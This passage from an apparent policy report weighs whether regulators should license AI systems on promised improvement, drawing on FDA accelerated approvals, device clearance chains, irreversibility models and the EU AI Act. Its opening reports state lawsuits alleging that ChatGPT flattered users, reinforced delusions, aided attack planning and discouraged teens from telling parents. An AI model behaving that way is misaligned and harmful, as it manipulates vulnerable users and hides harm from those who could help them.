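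The eight states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Iowa also alleges that it coached people to commit suicide (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). The states have not yet proved any of these claims.

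OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take breaks, and that no system can be perfect. In August 2026 it introduced a version of ChatGPT with stronger safeguards for teenagers. It also says that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten of its teenage users use it for learning, information, skills or productivity.

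The average is weak evidence about the users at greatest risk. If 1% of teenagers used ChatGPT for five hours a day and the rest for ten minutes, the average would be only about 13 minutes.

Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling parents, friends or the authorities what they have told the chatbot. If that is true, less information reached the people most likely to notice and report harm, which makes it harder to learn from field data.

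The suits could also make developers less open about their mistakes. Florida's complaint quotes OpenAI's April 2025 admission about GPT-4o's flattery, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. A company has a reason to publish less about its failures if plaintiffs may later quote its candid accounts in a lawsuit. A licence that required every developer to disclose such failures would at least remove the advantage of staying silent.

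### Approved products as the standard for later ones

Regulators can come to depend on a product too, by using it as a benchmark. In the United States, a manufacturer can often get a medical device cleared by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, usually without a new clinical trial. Most AI medical devices have reached the American market this way.

A weakness in the first product can outlast the product. In 1996 the FDA cleared ProteGen, a mesh sling for treating urinary incontinence, and in 1998 it cleared another company's sling by comparison with it. ProteGen's manufacturer recalled its sling in 1999 after patients suffered complications, but the second sling remained on the market and became the comparison for later ones. A voluntary recall doesn't by itself prevent other manufacturers from using the recalled device as a comparison for their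 own.

Small increases in risk can also accumulate. If studies cannot detect that a new device is 10% riskier than the last, five generations in a row could each pass as equivalent to the one before while the risk rose by 61%.

Improvement credit would make this worse. If a regulator clears a diagnostic system below the release threshold because its developer has promised to improve it, a competitor could win clearance by matching that system's current performance without promising any improvement. The regulator could avoid this by not accepting the first system as a comparison until it meets the full threshold.

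### Releases and injuries that nobody can reverse

OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o because it controlled the servers. Other developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a trained model consists of, and anyone can then copy, run and modify the model. If one of these developers later finds a dangerous fault, it can issue a corrected version but cannot delete the copies other people have made.

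Responsible users will probably switch to the corrected version. People who want the fault, perhaps because it helps them commit fraud, will keep the old one, so even a perfect correction may do nothing to reduce deliberate misuse. They can also remove much of a published model's safety training with modest further training.

Publishing weights has advantages. The #Keep4o protesters, for example, would not have lost the model if they had owned a copy. But the first published version may stay in use indefinitely, so a regulator should give no credit for expected improvements and judge that version as if it will never get safer.

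*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines a change as practically irreversible if no group that wanted to reverse it would have the knowledge and resources to do so. Widely copied model weights fit that definition. The paper also applies it to technologies that people's lives have come to depend on, so a system may become practically irreversible even if a company could technically switch it off.

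Sometimes officials can stop a system but cannot repair the harm it did. In the Netherlands, authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, and the country's data protection agency found that they had used a risk classification system. The software was only one part of a harsh policy. Dobbe describes families who fell deep into debt and had to sell their homes or cars, as well as forced divorces and suicides. The government could stop using the software and pay compensation, but it could not undo the suicides or give families back the years they lost.

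### Whether irreversible harm favours waiting

Economists disagree about what a regulator should do when early use might cause permanent damage. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) argue for slow adoption. In their model, each industry can switch to a new technology that may prove disastrous, and if it does, some of those that switched cannot switch back. An industry should therefore adopt the technology only when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with a disastrous technology.

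As time passes without a disaster, adoption becomes safer. In one example, the technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years to appear on average. After 20 quiet years the chance has dropped to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%. If half of the industries that adopt the technology could not abandon it, and the damage would be one to five times an industry's output, the best path reaches full adoption in about 40 years.

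For a technology that improves faster, the best path takes almost 60 years, because the damage grows with the technology's power. The economists chose the inputs behind these figures for illustration, so the direction of the result is more informative than the number of years.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, traces Acemoglu and Lensman's conclusion to one assumption, that society learns about harm at the same speed however many industries use the technology. They argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans instead assumes that harm becomes visible only through use, and that wider use makes it more likely to be discovered.

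Suppose a technology could be used for two years and has a 35% chance of being harmful. Each year of full use brings a gain of 1 if it is safe and a loss of 2 if it is harmful. The expected result is a loss of 0.05 a year, so a regulator who expected to learn nothing would refuse to license it. But in Gans's model, a year of full use reveals for certain whether the technology is harmful. If the regulator can then withdraw a harmful technology, the second year has an expected gain of 0.65, and the expected total for both years is a gain of 0.60.

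If adoption is permanent, full release loses 0.10 over the two years. The best choice is then to release the technology to about 46% of its potential users and expand in the second year if no harm appears, for an expected gain of 0.10. Irreversibility therefore makes the case for early use much weaker but does not always rule it out.

Gans compares each situation with one in which the regulator learns nothing.

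| How the regulator learns | Effect on early adoption if it can be reversed | Effect on early adoption if it cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Speeds it up | Slows it if the regulator expects a net benefit; can speed it up if the regulator expects a net loss |
| Through tests and the passage of time | None | Slows it if the regulator expects a net benefit; none otherwise |

In the permanent version of the example, waiting a year would be just as good as the partial release if tests during that year had a 22% chance of exposing any real harm. With better tests, waiting would be better. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much a regulator can learn without general release. Gans accepts that laboratory tests are useful where laboratory conditions resemble those outside, while Acemoglu and Lensman accept that adoption in a few industries might teach people how to use the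 technology safely.

Gans's model overstates the value of wide release, partly because it assumes that full use always reveals harm. In practice, reports of harm are often incomplete. If full use had only a 50% chance of revealing harm, the reversible release in the example would gain 0.25 instead of 0.60.

The model also makes the chance of discovery proportional to adoption, whereas common faults appear quickly even in small trials. A trial of 30,000 uses has a 95% chance of encountering a fault that occurs once in 10,000, so expanding to 30 million uses would add almost nothing to the chance of finding it and would harm more people. Wide release reveals more about very rare harms and about changes in how a whole society behaves, but those are also the harms that field data are most likely to miss and that regulators would find hardest to reverse.

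Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a company that learns both by expanding a technology and by waiting, but cannot shrink the technology once it has expanded it. The company may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. They prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result by capping how fast the technology can grow and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives.

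Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider a version in which a dangerous technology can become safe over time. They assume that wider use makes harms no easier to fix, and possibly harder. Proponents of improvement credit usually assume the opposite, that more use brings faster improvement. If Koh and Sanguanmoo's assumption is closer to the truth, rapid release would delay the improvement the regulator had counted on.

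## Drugs approved before their benefit is confirmed

Improvement credit also depends on developers keeping the promises they make at approval. Medicine has the longest record of such promises. Since 1992, the FDA has let companies sell some drugs for serious diseases before anyone knows whether they help patients live longer or feel better, on condition that the companies find out afterwards. The FDA's *CDER Drug and Biologic Accelerated Approvals Based on a Surrogate Endpoint* (2025) lists 333 of these accelerated approvals up to June 2025.

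### How accelerated approval works

Showing that a drug lengthens life can take years, so accelerated approval relies on a surrogate endpoint, a measure that changes sooner and is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For cancer drugs, it is usually the share of patients whose tumours shrink. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. The FDA converts the approval into a regular one if the trial succeeds and can withdraw it if the trial fails. Each approval covers one use, meaning a particular disease in a particular group of patients, so a drug can lose approval for one use and keep it for others.

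The early evidence is often limited. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examined 102 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs that the FDA later converted to full approval. The trials behind the original approvals had a median of 143 patients, and about two thirds had no comparison group. Without one, doctors can usually attribute a tumour's shrinking to the drug, because tumours seldom shrink on their own, but they can't tell how long the same patients would have lived without the drug.

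The FDA approved Zepzelca for small cell lung cancer in June 2020 because it shrank tumours. Attobrah (2026), in *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*, reports that patients in its confirmatory trial of 724 people did not live longer on Zepzelca alone than on chemotherapy. Median survival was 8.7 months on Zepzelca and 10.7 months on chemotherapy. Serious side effects from treatment were about half as common with Zepzelca (35% against 64%).

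The FDA withdrew the approval on 30 September 2026, less than four months after the company announced the result. Zepzelca had been on sale for more than six years by then, and getting the result had taken nearly all of that time.

### Late trials

The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) reviewed the 278 accelerated approvals granted by the end of 2021. Companies had not finished the confirmatory trials for 104 of them, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original due date. In four cases, the delay was between five and nearly twelve years.

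This one-third share understates how often trials run late, because the total includes many unfinished trials that were not yet due. Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome looked instead at 100 trials that companies had finished, or should have finished, by September 2021. According to HCPLive, 54 were late. Companies had completed half of these, typically a year after the deadline. ConsultantLive reports that 93% of the trials for diseases other than cancer were late, compared with 46% of the cancer trials.

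Skydel, Egilman and colleagues (2022), in *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services*, found that the FDA's deadlines allowed companies a median of 49 months to complete all the trials required for a drug. They note that the FDA often allows more than twice the time needed to measure the main outcome.

Some delays have innocent causes. BioPharma Dive mentions changes in standard treatment and in who owns the drug. Approval itself can cause delay, because patients who can get a drug from their doctor have little reason to join a trial where they might get a placebo.

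Safety studies can also fall behind. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) describes Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases. The FDA approved it in 2021 over the objections of its own experts and required a safety study of 300 patients. By autumn 2025 the study had enrolled 21. Meanwhile, the FDA identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug had possibly or probably caused. Liver damage was one of the risks the study was supposed to measure. In April 2026 the agency proposed withdrawing the drug.

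A company can also profit from delaying a confirmatory trial. Suppose a drug earns $200 million a year until a trial shows that it doesn't work. If the company puts the chance of failure at 20%, each year of delay is worth about $40 million to it. AJMC (2025) quotes the inspector general's finding that Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public health insurers, spent more than $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on drugs with overdue confirmatory trials.

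A company that is confident in its drug has more reason to seek conversion quickly. Skydel and colleagues found that median yearly public spending on converted drugs rose from $35 million before conversion to $199 million afterwards, though approvals for additional diseases also raised sales. In the study by Tibau and colleagues, drugs that lengthened life took a median of 2.2 years to convert, compared with 3.7 years for the others. Large benefits show up sooner in a trial, which probably explains part of the gap.

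Tibau and colleagues conclude that a trial's delay is reason enough for doctors and patients to be cautious. A regulator of AI systems could likewise treat a missed deadline as weak evidence that the developer expects bad results.

### Makena's twelve years on the market

The FDA took even longer to remove Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth. *Safety review of hydroxyprogesterone caproate* reports that in the original trial, 36% of women on the hormone gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those on placebo. The FDA treated longer pregnancies as a sign that babies would be healthier, and required a second trial to check whether they were.

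That second trial enrolled 1,708 women. Of those on Makena, 11% gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 12% on placebo, and the babies fared about equally well in both groups (RAPS, 2020). The trial failed to reproduce the drug's effect on the surrogate itself, the length of pregnancy. The failure to confirm a benefit was therefore not due to the choice of surrogate, and the trial could not test whether longer pregnancies meant healthier babies.

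| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2011 | The FDA approves Makena and requires a second trial |
| Late 2018 | The company completes the trial |
| March 2019 | The company announces that the trial found no benefit |
| October 2019 | Outside advisers vote 9 to 7 for withdrawal |
| October 2020 | The FDA proposes withdrawal and the company asks for a hearing |
| October 2022 | After the hearing, the advisers vote 14 to 1 for withdrawal |
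| April 2023 | The FDA withdraws the approval |

The public waited eight years for the result and then another four for the FDA to act on it. Covis, which owned Makena by the end, repeatedly asked to keep selling it while doing more research. FDA staff replied in a briefing that nobody could run another placebo-controlled trial while the drug remained approved, and that they expected a new trial to take at least ten years.

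Perrone (2023), in *FDA orders immediate withdrawal of only drug approved for preterm birth prevention*, notes that the agency had never before forced a drug off the market after approving it on promising early data. In earlier cases, companies had given in once the FDA made its intentions clear. The company behind Zepzelca also gave in quickly, but it kept another approved use for the drug, whereas Covis, which sold the preterm birth drug Makena, stood to lose its drug's only approved use. A developer whose business depends on a single licensed AI system would probably resist withdrawal, as Covis did.

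Doctors could hardly have discovered the problem from their own patients. In the second trial, 88% of women on placebo carried their pregnancies to at least 35 weeks, so an injection that did nothing would have appeared to work for most patients.

Makena was an extreme case, but long stays on the market are not unusual. The FDA's *Withdrawn*, a list of cancer uses that have lost accelerated approval, had 31 entries by November 2024. Twelve of those uses had kept their approval for more than five years, and three for more than ten.

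Doctors sometimes cut back on a drug before the regulator acts. Craven (2025), in *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval*, describes research on cancer drugs that lost one use but stayed on the market for another. Use of these drugs declined after the confirmatory trial failed, and the researchers found that doctors responded quickly to such warnings. However, doctors can respond this way only once someone has completed the trial.

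### Confirmation by another surrogate

A company can also do everything the FDA requires without establishing whether its drug helps patients. By the end of 2020, the FDA had granted regular approval to 22 of the 38 drugs studied by Skydel and colleagues. For 14 of those 22, the confirmatory trials succeeded on another surrogate measure. For example, a drug first approved because it shrinks tumours may win regular approval because it delays their growth.

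Approving a cancer drug without evidence that it extends survival can be reasonable. Some cancers progress so slowly that a survival trial would take a decade, and patients may switch treatments in the meantime, which makes the results harder to compare. Tibau and colleagues rated the benefit as high in 46 of the 98 confirmatory trials they could score, and low in 23, using a scale that accounts for survival, side effects and quality of life. Still, only a third of their 102 trials showed longer survival.

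A licence that required a developer to "provide evidence of safety within two years" would have the same loophole. The developer of a driving system could meet the requirement by showing that disengagements had fallen, though these are a poor measure of safety. The regulator would have to specify the outcome to be measured at the time of approval, when it has the most influence over the developer.

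The prospect of a later trial may also make a weak application easier to accept. In a second review, HHS OIG examined 24 accelerated approvals and raised concerns about three, which the FDA had granted despite doubts from its own reviewers, outside advisers or both. Two of the three drugs are now off the market. According to Pharmacy Times (2025), the inspector general called the confirmatory trial the FDA's "primary guardrail" and said it had been "limited in execution".

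### What patients gained from early access

Despite these failures, the programme may have done more good than harm. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) examines this for patients in Medicare, which insures Americans aged 65 and over. It covers 90 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2012 to 2020. By November 2024, the FDA had converted 51 of these to regular approval and withdrawn approval for 16, while 23 still awaited confirmation.

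For each use, the researchers estimated how many Medicare patients started the drug early, meaning before the FDA converted or withdrew the approval, or before the end of 2020. They then applied survival figures from clinical trials to calculate how many extra years those patients would have lived by the end of 2022, compared with patients on the usual treatment. The result for each drug depends on three things:

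life years gained ≈ patients starting per year × years of early access × average gain per patient

If 1,000 patients a year start a drug during two years of early access and each gains six months, the total gain is 1,000 life years. If the company confirms the benefit in one year, the total drops to 500, because patients in the second year would have received the drug under regular approval. Accelerated approval therefore gets less credit for good drugs that companies confirm quickly, while useless drugs can stay in early access and reach more patients. For breast cancer, early access averaged 16 months for uses that lengthened life and 36 months for those that did not.

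In all, 178,708 patients got early access. Of these, 45.3% received drugs that proved to lengthen life, 48.2% received drugs that did not, and 6.5% received drugs whose effect on survival is unknown. About 17% received drugs for uses that the FDA later withdrew, and that share had risen to about a quarter by 2020.

Together the patients gained an estimated 76,164 years of life, or about five months each on average. But three of the 90 approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, accounted for 68.4% of that gain. The extra cost to Medicare was $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained. The cost per year gained ranged from about $26,000 for melanoma to $4.5 million for breast cancer. American health economists often use $100,000 to $150,000 as the limit of good value.

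Measured only by years of life, this record supports the averaging rule, since the gains from a few excellent drugs outweighed the rest. The record would be much less reassuring with fewer approvals, because a regulator that granted only ten of the 90, chosen at random, would have had a 70% chance of missing all three of the most valuable drugs. An authority that licenses a handful of AI systems can't count on a rare excellent one to make up for the others.

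The estimate has errors in both directions. Naci and colleagues counted survival gains that may have been due to chance and left out harm from side effects, which makes early access look better. They also assumed no gain where survival data were missing and stopped counting at the end of 2022, when some patients were still alive, which makes early access look worse.

An industry-sponsored study estimated the gain at 263,000 life years. It covered the whole United States, so a higher figure was to be expected, but it excluded 47% of the eligible approvals and relied partly on studies without random assignment.

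Imatinib, a treatment for chronic myeloid leukaemia, is the clearest success. The FDA approved it in May 2001 because it restored patients' blood counts and often cleared their bone marrow of cells carrying an abnormal chromosome. In a later trial that confirmed the benefit, about 83% of the patients who started on imatinib were still alive after ten years. If the FDA had waited for those survival figures, many people would have been denied an effective treatment.

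The surrogate was unusually trustworthy in this case. The abnormal chromosome makes a protein that drives the disease, and imatinib blocks that protein, so clearing the abnormal cells meant removing the cause of the illness. The effect was also very large, and regulators could see both things when they approved the drug. A safety measure for an AI system is also more trustworthy the closer it is to the cause of harm. For example, how often a car fails to stop for a school bus is a better measure of the danger to children than how often a human driver takes control.

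### The 2022 reform

In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval or begin within a set time afterwards. Companies must also report on the trial's progress every six months, according to RAPS.

Tibau and colleagues found that approvals with a confirmatory trial already under way took a median of 2.8 years to convert to regular approval, compared with 5.6 years for the rest. Some of this difference is due to the head start, and companies with strong drugs may be more willing to begin early. But starting early probably also helps because it is easier to recruit patients while the trial is the only way to get the drug.

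The law also simplified withdrawal. A company no longer has the right to a hearing like the one over Makena, although it can still meet senior FDA officials, appeal in writing and, in some cases, ask for an outside committee's opinion. Lawyers writing for JD Supra expect companies to still get an adequate chance to propose solutions before they lose an approval.

It is too early to say how much the reform has changed. BioCentury's *FDA’s April approvals include slimmer label for Xpovio, two NMEs* (2026) reports that the FDA had converted 124 cancer approvals and withdrawn 31 by May 2026, with no withdrawals between 2024 and April 2026. The lack of withdrawals may mean that companies were submitting better drugs or that the FDA was slow to remove bad ones.

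The power to require that the trial start before approval is probably the more useful change. Before approval, a company that wants to sell its drug has a strong reason to start the trial. Afterwards, the regulator can enforce the promise to complete it only by threatening to withdraw a drug that patients and doctors already use.

### Approvals that lapse

In the United States, an accelerated approval continues until the FDA or the company ends it. Japan has a stricter system for regenerative products, such as treatments made from living cells. *Japan's R&D and Application Practices* (2026), from the country's medical research agency, AMED, explains that a product can win conditional approval if the company has confirmed that it is safe and can reasonably predict that it works. The approval initially lasts up to seven years, then lapses unless the company has applied again with better evidence.

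The latest decisions came on 6 March 2026, when Japan's health ministry approved the world's first two treatments made from induced pluripotent stem cells, which are ordinary cells reprogrammed so that they can grow into other types. The treatments are ReHeart, a sheet of heart muscle cells, and Amchepry, nerve cells for Parkinson's disease (Jiji Press, *Japan OKs World’s 1st iPS Cell Treatments*, 2026). Public insurance will cover both once the companies apply. Progress Educational Trust quotes a Japanese surgeon, Hiroshi Kawaguchi, who objects that the trials had only seven or eight patients, followed them for one or two years and had no randomised comparison group.

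HeartSheet, an earlier treatment for severe heart failure that used the patient's own muscle cells, was taken off the market under this deadline. It won conditional approval in 2015, and in 2024 an expert panel concluded that its maker had not shown that it worked. The removal came nearly nine years after approval because the ministry had extended the original term.

Japan's ordinary cancer drugs do not face the same deadline, and their record is weaker. *Assessment of Surrogate End Point Trends in Clinical Trials* (Maeda, Shingai and colleagues, 2023) found that Japan approved 212 cancer treatments on surrogate endpoints between 2001 and 2020. Companies had completed later survival trials for only 37 of them, partly because many approvals did not require them. Of those 37 trials, 22 found no survival benefit. Regulators still kept 20 of the 22 treatments after a formal re-examination that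 considered other evidence, in many cases for reasons the researchers could not determine.

The European Union's conditional authorisation lasts one year, compared with seven in Japan. Regulators can renew it every year while the company is still gathering evidence, so the shorter term does little if they always renew. Maeda and colleagues cite research showing that about a third of cancer drugs in the EU still had unfinished obligations five years after approval.

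The right length for a deadline depends on how long good products need. The conversion times that Tibau and colleagues collected give some idea for cancer drugs:

| | A quarter took longer than | Half took longer than |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals that the FDA converted | 4.8 years | 3.1 years |
| Approvals that ended in withdrawal | 7.9 years | 3.8 years |

A strict three-year limit would have removed about half the drugs that later won regular approval, unless their makers had worked faster. A seven-year limit would have removed fewer than a quarter of them and still ended more than a quarter of the failed approvals sooner.

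A fixed limit can still force a bad choice. If Makena's approval had lasted seven years, it would have expired in February 2018, months before the company completed the trial. The FDA would have had to extend the approval without the evidence or withdraw a drug that many doctors regarded as standard care. A lapse rule works best when the regulator also requires the trial to start early, so that results arrive before the deadline.

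### What carries over to AI systems

Companies and regulators may behave in much the same way with AI as they have with drugs, but a drug does not change after approval. Imatinib was as good a drug in 2001 as it was ten years later. When the FDA approves a drug under this programme, it believes that the drug probably works already and is waiting for proof, and it does not expect the drug to improve. The programme's successes therefore do not support forecasts that an AI system will become safer.

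Improvement credit requires more of an AI developer than early approval requires of a drug company, because the developer must make the system safer and then show that it has done so. If each step had an independent 80% chance of success by the deadline, the chance of both succeeding would be only 64%. Updates to the system can also make earlier safety evidence out of date, whereas the results of an imatinib trial still apply years later because the drug is the same.

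The ability to change a system also helps the developer and the regulator. When a drug fails its trial, the FDA can do little except restrict or end its use, but a developer may be able to repair a failing AI system. The regulator can then order a correction, which it may be more willing to do than order a withdrawal because a correction is milder. But the developer can always say that the next version will solve the problem, much as Covis kept asking for time to do another study. A licence would need to limit how often the regulator can accept that answer.

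Drug companies confirm benefits through controlled trials. Naci and colleagues consider existing insurance claims and electronic health records an inadequate substitute. Doctors prescribed Makena for years without learning that it was useless, which weakens the argument that release itself supplies the evidence a regulator needs. An AI developer that promises only to monitor its system is promising less than drug companies do, and drug companies have often been late with their trials.

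Controlled trials should be easier for software, however, because a software company can randomise the users it already has, while a drug company may need years to recruit several hundred patients. Regulators could therefore set much shorter deadlines for measuring common harms, and would have less reason to excuse delays.

Limiting the number of people exposed is harder with an AI system than with a new drug. A patient needs a prescription to get a new cancer drug, and fewer than 180,000 Medicare patients received one early over nine years. GPT-4o still had more daily users than that when OpenAI retired it. Mistakenly approving an AI system could affect far more people before the evidence was available, unless the licence capped the number of users.

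Patients who take these drugs usually have a serious illness and few alternatives, so they may die if approval is delayed. But Naci and colleagues cite research in which many cancer patients strongly wanted to be certain that a drug would improve their chance of survival, and some were willing to wait longer for the evidence.

People with a good alternative have less reason to accept an unproven product. A passenger who can take an ordinary taxi loses little if the regulator makes a robotaxi company wait another year. The case for early approval would be stronger for a diagnostic system used in a clinic with no specialist nearby, because patients there might otherwise get no diagnosis.

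## Approving an AI system's future changes in advance

A drug stays the same after approval, but a developer may want to update an AI system every few weeks. American and European law both let developers get some of those updates approved along with the first version. This makes it easier to improve a product after release, but the first version must still meet the release threshold without counting the planned improvements.

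### Change plans at the FDA

Ordinarily, a manufacturer that changes a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness must apply to the FDA again before selling the new version. Retraining an AI model can be such a change. While the FDA reviews the application, patients keep using the old version. If an update would cut harms from 20 a year to 10, a five-month review would lead to about four harms that the update would have prevented.

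In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA another option in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer can describe future changes in its first application, and the FDA can approve that description along with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again. The FDA calls the description a predetermined change control plan, here called a pre-authorised change plan.

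The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a version from December 2024. Its recommendations do not bind manufacturers. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that it covers all three main routes to the American market, including clearance by comparison with an earlier device. As Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, explains, a plan has three parts:

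1. A description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make.
2. The method for developing, testing and releasing them, including the results that a new version must achieve.
3. An assessment of how the changes could affect patients, both one at a time and together.

A plan can cover retraining to improve performance, new inputs such as images from another brand of scanner, or adjustments for a particular group of patients. The device must keep its intended use. The manufacturer should not release a new version that fails the plan's tests. Changes outside the plan remain subject to the ordinary rules.

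A company might make software that warns nurses when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. At approval, the software detects 90% of unstable episodes but raises many false alarms. The plan lets the company retrain it to reduce false alarms, as long as it still detects at least 90% of episodes in a set of test patients. A version that cuts false alarms by 30% and detects 91% of episodes passes, but one that halves false alarms and detects only 87% fails, even though nurses might prefer it. To sell the software for predicting instability 15 minutes ahead, the company needs a new application, because prediction is a different use.

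A plan that sets a pass mark without fixing the number of test cases also leaves the developer a lot of freedom. With only 300 episodes, for example, a version that detects 91% of them could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 87% to 94%.

### The first version must pass unaided

Under section 515C, the FDA may approve a change plan only if the device is safe and effective without any of the planned changes. The alarm software must be good enough to sell with its original false alarms, even if the company never retrains it. Ropes & Gray (2024), a law firm, describes the changes as pre-authorised within the initial application, so the company doesn't need to submit later applications for them, but the initial application must still justify selling the device as it stands.

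Later improvements don't raise the threshold for competitors either. When another company seeks clearance by comparing its product with a device that has a change plan, the FDA uses the version of that device it originally reviewed. A device could improve greatly over five years, and competitors would still need to match only the first version.

Reviewers could still informally give credit for planned improvements. A reviewer who is unsure whether the false alarms are tolerable may be more inclined to approve the first version when the company has a detailed plan for reducing them. The health department's inspector general had a similar concern about drugs whose confirmatory trials were still to come. Reviewers could guard against this by deciding on the first version before they read the plan.

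Outsiders can see little of how these changes turn out. A change under a plan needs no new application, so it doesn't produce a new clearance in the FDA's public database, and the test results stay in the company's files. Adverse-event reports are a poor substitute because many lack even a date. A licensing authority could require developers to publish the result of every planned change, including versions that failed and never reached patients. That would also give regulators a record, which they now lack, of how often developers achieve the improvements they plan.

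### Systems that keep learning under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or as safety components of medical devices. Before a company puts such a system on the market, it must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. It needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", a change that it did not plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

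Article 43(4) deals with systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. As with the FDA, the first version must meet the requirements before any learning takes place.

The biggest difference is that providers write and approve their own change plans for most of the stand-alone uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment and credit scoring, because they carry out the assessment themselves. This gives them a reason to describe future changes broadly. A company that wrote "periodic retraining to maintain or improve accuracy" might try to fit almost any update under that description.

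The requirements are also flexible. The Act calls for an "appropriate" level of accuracy but does not set a number, so a provider could choose a low level for the first version while assuring customers that the system will learn. The promised improvement would not count towards compliance, but if the threshold were low enough, the first version could comply without it.

Two other articles address what happens after release. Article 15(4) requires providers to eliminate feedback loops in learning systems, or reduce them as far as possible, and to take measures against those that remain. The article doesn't require a separate source of evidence that would reveal a loop, such as the patrol log in the policing example. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, under a plan written in advance, and to check that the system still complies.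 Much of that data has to come from the hospitals, employers and other organisations that use the system.

These provisions have no track record yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

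### Use before authorisation in the TEMPO pilot

The FDA's TEMPO pilot comes closer to an exception because its devices can reach patients without authorisation. The FDA announced it in December 2025 alongside ACCESS, a Medicare programme that pays for chronic care based on whether patients' health improves. ArentFox Schiff's *Staying on TEMPO* describes the pair as a test of whether limited, supervised use can close the gap between developing a product and getting it authorised and insured. Makers need evidence to get authorisation, but they have few ordinary patients to collect it from until their products are authorised.

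According to the FDA's *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2025), the agency may also choose not to enforce its rules on studies of unauthorised devices, informed consent and ethical review. Healthcare organisations in ACCESS must still obtain what the law firm Hogan Lovells calls "enhanced consent", which includes telling patients that the device is part of an FDA pilot.

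The FDA asks promising applicants for data showing that the device is "adequately safe" and works as designed, but they need only show a "reasonable expectation" that it could benefit patients. It also suggests that they submit performance goals, a statistical plan, a date for seeking authorisation, and a schedule of interim reports, for example every six months. Fixing the goals and the statistical plan early would make it harder for a maker to pick a flattering measure later, as some drug companies could when they used one surrogate to confirm another.

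TEMPO therefore postpones proof of benefit. It does not give improvement credit, because its terms do not assume that a device will become safer. Of the three release rules, it is a conditional rule of the evidence kind, although the FDA neither approves the device nor promises to. The agency warns that taking part does not indicate whether it will eventually authorise the device.

On 22 July 2026, the FDA chose Dexcom as the first participant in its digital device pilot. *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* (Becker's Behavioral Health) lists three more by 21 August. The pilot has room for about 40.

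| Company | What the device does | Intended patients |
|---|---|---|
| Dexcom | Combines glucose readings with AI guidance | People with prediabetes, or being screened for it or for type 2 diabetes |
| Cadence | Helps clinicians start and adjust blood pressure drugs | Adults with stage 2 hypertension |
| Limbic | Delivers cognitive behavioural therapy through an AI voice agent | Medicare patients with depression or anxiety |
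| SonderMind | Supports therapy or medication through a smartphone app | Adults aged 22 and over with moderate depression or anxiety |

### How much the pilot can teach the FDA

The evidence behind these devices varies. MedTech Dive (2026) reports that blood pressure fell by an average of 7/5 mm Hg over 30 weeks in a retrospective analysis of more than 23,000 people using Cadence's software. That average alone doesn't show how much of the fall the software caused, because people usually start such programmes when their readings are high, and unusually high readings tend to fall even without treatment. TEMPO could produce more results like this, because the FDA's notice doesn't require a comparison group.

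Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026) describes a randomised study published by Limbic. The study assigned 227 volunteers with mild concerns, such as low mood or worry, to a single session with a human therapist, an ordinary language model, or the same model inside Limbic's software, which checks each message from the patient and each draft reply from the model. Clinicians then rated the transcripts without knowing who or what had conducted the session. Limbic's version scored 4.5 on average, higher than both the language model alone (3.2) and the human therapists. The ratings measured how competent the therapy looked in one session, and the study did not test whether patients recovered.

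The safety figures are harder to interpret. Limbic's detector for messages that suggest suicide or harm to others has an F1 score of 0.69, which combines the share of dangerous messages it catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A score of 0.69 could mean it catches every dangerous message but raises many false alarms, or it never raises a false alarm but catches only 53% of dangerous messages. A regulator would need the two shares separately. The detector is not the only protection, because Limbic excludes patients with suicidal thoughts and clinicians supervise everyone else, but patients' condition can change between calls.

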